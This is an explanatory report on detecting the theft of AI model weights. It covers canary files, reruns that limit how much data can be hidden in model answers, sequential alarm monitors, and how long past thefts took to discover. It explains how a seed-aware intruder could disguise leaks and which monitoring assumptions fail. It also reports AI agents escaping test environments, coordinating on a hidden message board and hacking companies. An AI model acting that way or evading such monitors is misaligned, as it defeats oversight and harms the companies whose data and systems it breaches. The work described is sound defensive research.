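Honest users have no reason to touch a decoy file, so its owner doesn't have to work out which users are thieves. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make one. An engineer adds a few lines of code to a model file, gives it a tempting name and leaves it in a private store. When someone loads the file, the code looks up an internet address that exists only for that decoy, and the lookup sends the owner an alert. The file can sit untouched for months and needs almost no attention. Anthropic says it also uses decoys but doesn't describe them.

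NVIDIA's method works only with file formats that run code when loaded, and NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats that do not. The alert also fails if the thief loads the file on a computer without internet access, as a careful spy service probably would. An insider who knows which file is real will avoid the decoy. Even a successful alert proves only that someone took the decoy, so the owner of the weights still has to find out whether the real ones were stolen too.

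### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

A company that sells access to its model can't cut its servers off from the outside world, because customers have to receive their answers. If it sends them a terabyte of data a day, a terabyte of weights would fit into one day's traffic. An intruder in control of a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to limit how much an intruder could hide like this.

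A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates the probability of every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. To hide data in the output, the intruder has to change some of the tokens.

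In the proposed system, one machine logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server picks some answers at random, runs the model on them again and compares the tokens. Checking takes much less computing than generating the answer because the server can process a whole answer in one pass instead of token by token. The security team then investigates large discrepancies.

The rerun doesn't always match, even when nobody has tampered with the server. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of customers a server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. To see how often this happens, Rinberg and colleagues asked an OpenAI model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the answers, every answer that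 had been identical so far continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for another model that they ran on their own machines, where they controlled the conditions.

The intruder can hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token. If Aₜ is the set of tokens it would accept at position t, the total that an undetected intruder can hide is at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

An intruder can hide log₂ n bits at a position with n acceptable tokens, which is one bit if there are two and none if there is only one. Without any check, the intruder could choose from the whole vocabulary, which allows about 16 bits per token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 20 near-ties between two candidates, the check reduces the maximum from about 16,000 bits to 20.

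Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, it cut the amount of data an intruder could hide without detection to less than 0.5% of what was possible without checking. The checker wrongly classed one legitimate token in 10,000 as dangerous, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. (The abstract omits the percent sign, apparently by mistake.) With 1 terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

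Two hundred days is longer than the median espionage intruder goes unnoticed, but the average BRICKSTORM intruder went unnoticed for 393 days and would have had time to finish. The 200 days are also a minimum, because the calculation assumes the intruder can use every answer the company sends and every acceptable token. However, the largest model tested was far smaller than one with a trillion parameters, and the test left out a common technique for speeding up answers, which can make more tokens acceptable.

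### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open when a company should raise the alarm. Raising it at the first dangerous token would produce many false alarms over a large number of tokens, even with a very low error rate. In a later test, 250 honest answers from a version of the same 30-billion-parameter model contained about 70,000 tokens. At one error per 10,000 tokens, a company should expect about seven false alarms from those answers, and the chance of none is below 0.1%.

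*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested that rule on four models. The rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of the sequences of 250 honest answers. It also missed every sequence from the cruder of two simulated attacks, because the altered tokens were all among the model's more likely choices and the rule classed none of them as dangerous. These failures are a fair criticism of the simple alarm, but not of the limit on hidden data, which doesn't depend on the alarm.

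Their own method, published in October 2026, adds up weak evidence from many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ, the weight it gives to the next answer, before seeing that answer.

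Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest and q is exactly right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If an attack puts suspicious mismatches in half the answers, the score grows by a factor of about 2.75 every two answers and passes 200 after ten or eleven.

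The monitor raises the alarm when its score reaches 200. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they have set q too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if a company checks the score after every answer.

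Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone is little reason for suspicion. Most honest mismatches occur when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, and rounding is a poor explanation when one token is well ahead. The monitor therefore keeps seven scores, each with a different minimum gap between the top two tokens, and averages them.

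In the cruder attack, the intruder could not see the seed and so did not know which token the rerun would produce. The monitor detected this attack in all 1,000 simulated sequences for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An intruder who knew the seed could make its changes look like ordinary rounding errors. Against this attack, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every sequence with one 32-billion-parameter model, after a median of 85 answers. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers, because ordinary mismatches were more varied and the intruder's changes were harder to distinguish from them.

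A leak that slow would take a long time to deliver a large model. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1,000 gigabytes a day is 250 billion tokens. If every token leaked 0.030 bits, the intruder would get just under 1 gigabyte a day and need almost three years to get a terabyte. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the leak does not protect small secrets such as passwords, because they take up so few bits.

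The monitor might do better in a real company. The researchers estimated q from only 125 honest answers per model, so their formula allows for up to 5.6% of honest answers containing a kind of mismatch that never appeared in the sample. With 100,000 honest answers, that limit would fall to about 0.007%, and much weaker signs of an attack would raise the score.

### What the checks take for granted

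Both methods need a checking server that the intruder has not reached. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs are complete, that nobody can alter them, and that the intruder can neither predict which answers the server will check nor choose the random numbers. A company with an intruder deep in its network can't be sure of any of this. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using several checking servers run by separate teams, so that the intruder would have to defeat all of them.

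The 2026 method also requires the company to measure normal mismatches while it knows that its servers are not compromised. If the intruder is already hiding data then, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. Spies often go unnoticed for months, so this could easily happen. The company must also repeat the measurement when it changes the model, the hardware or the software, or when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

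Keri Warr, one of the researchers behind both papers, works at Anthropic. Neither paper names a company that uses the checks, though the first includes thanks to a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings".

The largest gap is that both methods examine only the model's answers, so they would miss an employee who copied the weights to a portable drive. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes and sends no data out over the company's network. Stopping or noticing that theft depends on guards, locked machines, access logs and the second person who approves the request.

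Another approach is to make the copied file useless. The company OPAQUE has published a standard that ties model weights to approved hardware. But according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

### When the model turns up elsewhere

If the thief offers the stolen model to the public, the owner has a good chance of recognising it. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, which the owner can then type into the suspect model. If the correct response is a ten-digit number chosen at random, an unrelated model would have about a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, so a correct response would be much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two aircraft.

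The phrase also helps distinguish theft from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's answers. Those answers would not normally include the secret response, so the rival's model would probably not have learned it.

A company can also hide a mark in the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues tested such marks and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. The company can try the secret phrase on any model that will answer a question, but it needs a copy of the suspect file to read the mark. A thief may be able to remove either by training the model further.

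All of this works only if the owner can query the stolen model. Banerjee thinks that activists might publish stolen weights on principle, but that a state probably would not, because it would damage its diplomatic relations if others learned of the theft. A state would also struggle to make money by selling access, since the original developer could probably run the model more cheaply. It would gain more by using the model privately, for surveillance, weapons work or its own AI research. The owner could not then test the model with the secret phrase, and might notice only that the state's laboratories were making unusually fast progress.

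If a state steals a model and keeps it to itself, the owner may have to rely on intelligence to discover the theft, as the victims of Soviet spying did. A defector might describe the stolen model, or an intelligence agency might find the file in a foreign network, where a hidden mark could show whose it was. Running a very large model takes many computers and engineers, so more people might know about the theft than knew about Bell's rolls of film. But nobody can predict when one of them will talk, and an agency that learns of the theft may not tell the company, in order to protect its source.

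## How quickly AI companies have noticed so far, and whether the old lags apply

By 5 December 2026, no leading AI company had publicly confirmed the theft of an unreleased model's weights. The day before, the *Financial Times* had reported on how well OpenAI and Anthropic could prevent such a theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had conceded much the same weakness and said that no leading developer was secure enough.

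The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A company or government that found a theft would have reasons to keep it secret, and victims have had little time to discover recent thefts. If discovery takes eight years on average and is equally likely in any year, only about a fifth of the thefts committed in December 2024 would have been discovered by now.

The closest public case is a leak from the French company Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed Mistral model online, and within days the company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral could recognise the model quickly because anyone could download it. Other incidents at AI companies involved documents, access to a model or customers' data, but they give some idea of how fast these companies notice an intruder.

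### A stolen discussion and a disloyal engineer

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, so the company found out within about four months. The executives did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024, fifteen months after the staff did.

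Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, went unnoticed for much longer. According to the American indictment, he copied confidential files from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Ding pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

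In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, he said he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads from 2022 and 2023.

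The theft went undiscovered for about 19 months. Agents arrested Ding in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Like Greg Chung at Boeing, Ding took material that his job let him read, and news from outside the company prompted the decisive search. But Google had a record of what he had done, while Boeing had to wait for the FBI to find the paper documents in Chung's house. Google's record had been available for more than a year before the company had a reason to look, and it let Google establish the theft soon afterward.

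### Using the model without taking it

In April 2026 a group of outsiders got access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was giving only to selected companies. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used this person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company to locate the model. Techyes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026) dates the access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

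By 22 April Anthropic was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", its spokesperson said. The lag was about two weeks at most, but the wording suggests Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outsider. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Anthropic could not have done so if the group had copied the weights.

Distillation also leaves a model's weights in place. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned that AI companies in China were using it to copy the abilities of leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They said the campaigns had been under way since at least late 2024. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the campaigns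 began in late 2024, at least one victim noticed within months.

A company is much more likely to notice distillation than a copied file, because the rival has to query the company's own servers. But detection has not ended the practice. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes Anthropic still blocking distillation attempts by Chinese firms more than a year and a half after OpenAI's statement.

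### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 other companies and holds some of their training data and unfinished models. Its breaches in October 2026 are the closest of these incidents to a theft of weights, although the weights belonged to its customers and were not those of a leading company's unreleased model.

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began telling customers the next day. Its first public statement reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 9 November the company announced that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports. (Secrets here are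 the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems.)

The announcement that weights were involved came 34 days after the intruder was discovered. Fireworks did not say when the first intrusion began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long discovery took. A customer who read the first statement could easily have concluded that its model was safe, though the investigation had only just begun.

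The second breach started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Attackers broke into the provider on 23 October, then reached the machines and ran their own program the next day. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes workplace software, heard of an incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that intruders might have reached its own customers' data. Counting from 24 October, the lag was less than a day for Fireworks and 13 days for Notion.

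Uber, another customer, had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks to use and set up alerts for it. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without setting off any of the alerts. With those credentials, the attacker appeared to Uber's systems to be Fireworks.

Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of crimes in which hackers hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Investigators at Google and Mandiant found that some victims had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, which are hard to miss. If someone copies the weights and runs them on other computers, the owner gets no such bill because the thief pays for the computing.

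### An alert is not yet recognition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move around the network. But the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) recounts these events from OpenAI's technical report.

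The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents downloaded four private collections of code and took control of at least one server. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A security team that reviews its alerts once a day could have missed most of it.

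When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents had carried out the intrusion. The company reported that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI systems, which puts its discovery lag at about a week or less. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later another internal alert went off, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice the following day.

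*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) gives the right delay if the count runs from the weekend of 11 July to the notice. By OpenAI's account, though, it did not know of its own part until 20 July, so it withheld the news for very little of that time. Recognition took 23 days from the June alert and about seven or eight weeks from the first signs in May.

OpenAI acknowledges in the report that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight makes the staff look worse than they were, because a company that tests hacking agents must see a lot of odd behaviour that leads to nothing. The same problem would arise in detecting the theft of weights. A company that moves large files every day will get alerts about them, and somebody has to decide quickly whether to interrupt expensive work over one. Google faced a similar decision when Ding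 explained away his December upload.

Other developers then checked their own tests. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its models' behaviour after OpenAI's case and found they had got into three companies. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems. One discovery gave people a reason to search for others, as it had in the linked arrests of the Cold War.

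These are the lags so far, with the date when the affected company knew that someone had got in or copied something:

| Incident | Start | Company knew | Lag | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | 19 months | news of his start-up, then Google's own records |
| OpenAI's forum | early 2023 | by April 2023 | up to 4 months | not disclosed |
| Distillation of OpenAI's models | late 2024 or earlier | by January 2025 | months, if it began in late 2024 | not disclosed |
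| Access to Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | by 22 April 2026 | up to 2 weeks | apparently an outside report |
| Hugging Face | 8 July 2026 | by 16 July 2026 | about a week or less | its own monitoring |
| Fireworks, first breach | not disclosed | 6 October 2026 | unknown | not disclosed |
| Fireworks, second breach | 24 October 2026 | 24 October 2026 | under a day | not disclosed |

All the known lags are far shorter than the eight-year median of the older cases. Some of that gap exists because the incidents are recent, and a theft in 2022 that takes eight years to discover would not be known yet. The incidents also differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but the only insider in the table went unnoticed for more than four times as long as any outsider whose lag is known. The fastest discoveries were of intruders who made little effort to hide or were running programs on the victim's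 machines.

### Whether the old lags apply

A company whose model weights are stolen still has the original, and a state can use the copy in private. The same was true of stolen weapon and aircraft designs, and it was the main reason those thefts took so long to discover. Banerjee concedes that selling access to stolen weights might be profitable in one case, where the owner had not released the model and it offered better value than anything on the market. A state would have to give up secrecy to profit this way. Logs are little help against a patient thief, because companies often delete them before anyone finds the intruder.

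AI companies also don't keep everything on their own systems. The outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, and the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider. The F-35's designs similarly leaked from suppliers' networks. Even a developer that watches its own servers closely may depend on a partner to notice a theft and report it promptly.

On the other hand, an AI company can use software to record every attempt to open the weights or send them out. Los Alamos had guards, safes and mail censors, but it could not record each time a physicist looked at a page, and Theodore Hall could describe the plutonium bomb to a Soviet contact from memory.

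An unfinished theft of model weights is also worth less than an unfinished theft of aircraft designs. Each drawing of an aircraft is useful on its own, so a spy who is caught halfway has already delivered half the benefit. A model with large parts of its weights missing will hardly work. If a company notices a slow transfer after two months of a planned four, it may still prevent nearly all the harm. Catching William Bell halfway could not have prevented the harm from the rolls of film he had already delivered.

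But automated monitoring covers only the copies and traffic connected to it, and the weights are kept in more places than the main store. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's software for blocking requests for help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. That safeguard protects against misuse, not theft, but a similar gap in the monitoring of outgoing files would give a thief eleven months to take the weights undetected.

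For these reasons, the eight-year median is a poor forecast of how long a theft of model weights would go unnoticed. It comes mostly from thefts of paper documents, and it reflects how long it took to break a codebook or for a Soviet officer to change sides. Mandiant's recent espionage figures, which range from about four months to a little over a year, are a better guide for hackers working over a network. The only figure for an insider at an AI company is Ding's 19 months, which might have been longer if he hadn't attended investors' conferences.

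If a thief evades the monitoring entirely, the company could take as long to discover the theft as the victims of Soviet spying did, because it would depend on the same kinds of outside sources. Discovery might take even longer unless the thief runs the model at scale, because a few people with a stolen file leave less of a trail than the hundreds of officers Directorate T employed.

### How long the stolen copy stays useful

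Discovering a theft within four months would have been a great success in any of the Cold War cases, but it may be too slow for an AI model, because models go out of date so quickly.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a lag of L months, the time horizon of the newest models therefore grows by a factor of

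2^(L / 3.6)

A lag of 122 days spans 1.1 doublings, so by the time the owner discovers the theft, the best models can handle tasks a little over twice as long as the stolen model could. Over the 393 days of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, task length would grow about 12-fold. Over three years it would grow about 1,000-fold, though the trend can't be relied on to continue that far.

Aircraft designs go out of date more slowly than AI models. Chung sent China manuals for the B-1 bomber in the mid-1980s, and the US Air Force was still flying the B-1 when agents searched his house in 2006. Even 21 years later, China could still have used the manuals to look for weaknesses in the aircraft, and the US could still have addressed those weaknesses once it learned of the theft.

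A simple model makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose a stolen design brings the thief a steady stream of benefit that halves every h years. The share of the total benefit that the thief has already had when the owner discovers the theft, L years later, is

1 − 2^(−L / h)

The table uses three values of h. The first is 3.6 months, on the assumption that a model loses half its value each time the newest models' time horizon doubles. The second, also for a model, is an assumed one year. The third, for an aircraft, is 15 years, an invented but plausible figure.

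| Discovery lag | Model, value halves in 3.6 months | Model, value halves in 1 year | Aircraft, value halves in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 122 days | 54% | 21% | 1.5% |
| 393 days | 92% | 53% | 5% |
| 3 years | over 99% | 88% | 13% |
| 8 years | over 99% | over 99% | 31% |

On the first assumption, an AI company that takes four months to notice is worse off than an aircraft company that takes eight years. That assumption is probably too harsh, because a time horizon measures what the newest models can do, and a stolen model doesn't get worse at its old tasks. A government searching intercepted messages might find the same model adequate for years. But even if the value halves only once a year, more than half of it is gone after a lag of 393 days.

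The fast ageing helps the owner because the harm from a single theft fades on its own, and a thief who wants to keep up has to come back for each new model, risking detection each time. If each transfer takes 14 days and the thief takes three models a year for three years, the transfers take 126 days in total. If half of all intruders are noticed within 122 days, the thief has about a 49% chance of completing all nine transfers unnoticed, compared with 92% for a single model. Fast progress therefore makes repeated theft easier to catch, but it does much less to stop a thief who needs only one copy.

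An AI company that discovers a theft late can do little to limit the damage. The Pentagon can still alter a fighter's radar after learning that the design was stolen, but an AI company cannot alter the thief's copy of its model, and it was going to replace the model within months anyway. It can close the route the thief used and warn others what the stolen model can do so they can prepare, but those warnings are most useful in the first few weeks.

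The gains from a stolen model may also last much longer than the model itself. A laboratory could use it to speed up research on its own next model, and would keep that gain after deleting the stolen file. A stolen model might also help a government break codes. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that American officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software able to break certain encryption standards. Faisal adds that the NSA believes foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day. If a stolen model could reproduce those discoveries, a few weeks' use might be enough to decrypt messages collected over years, and they would stay readable after the owner released a newer model.
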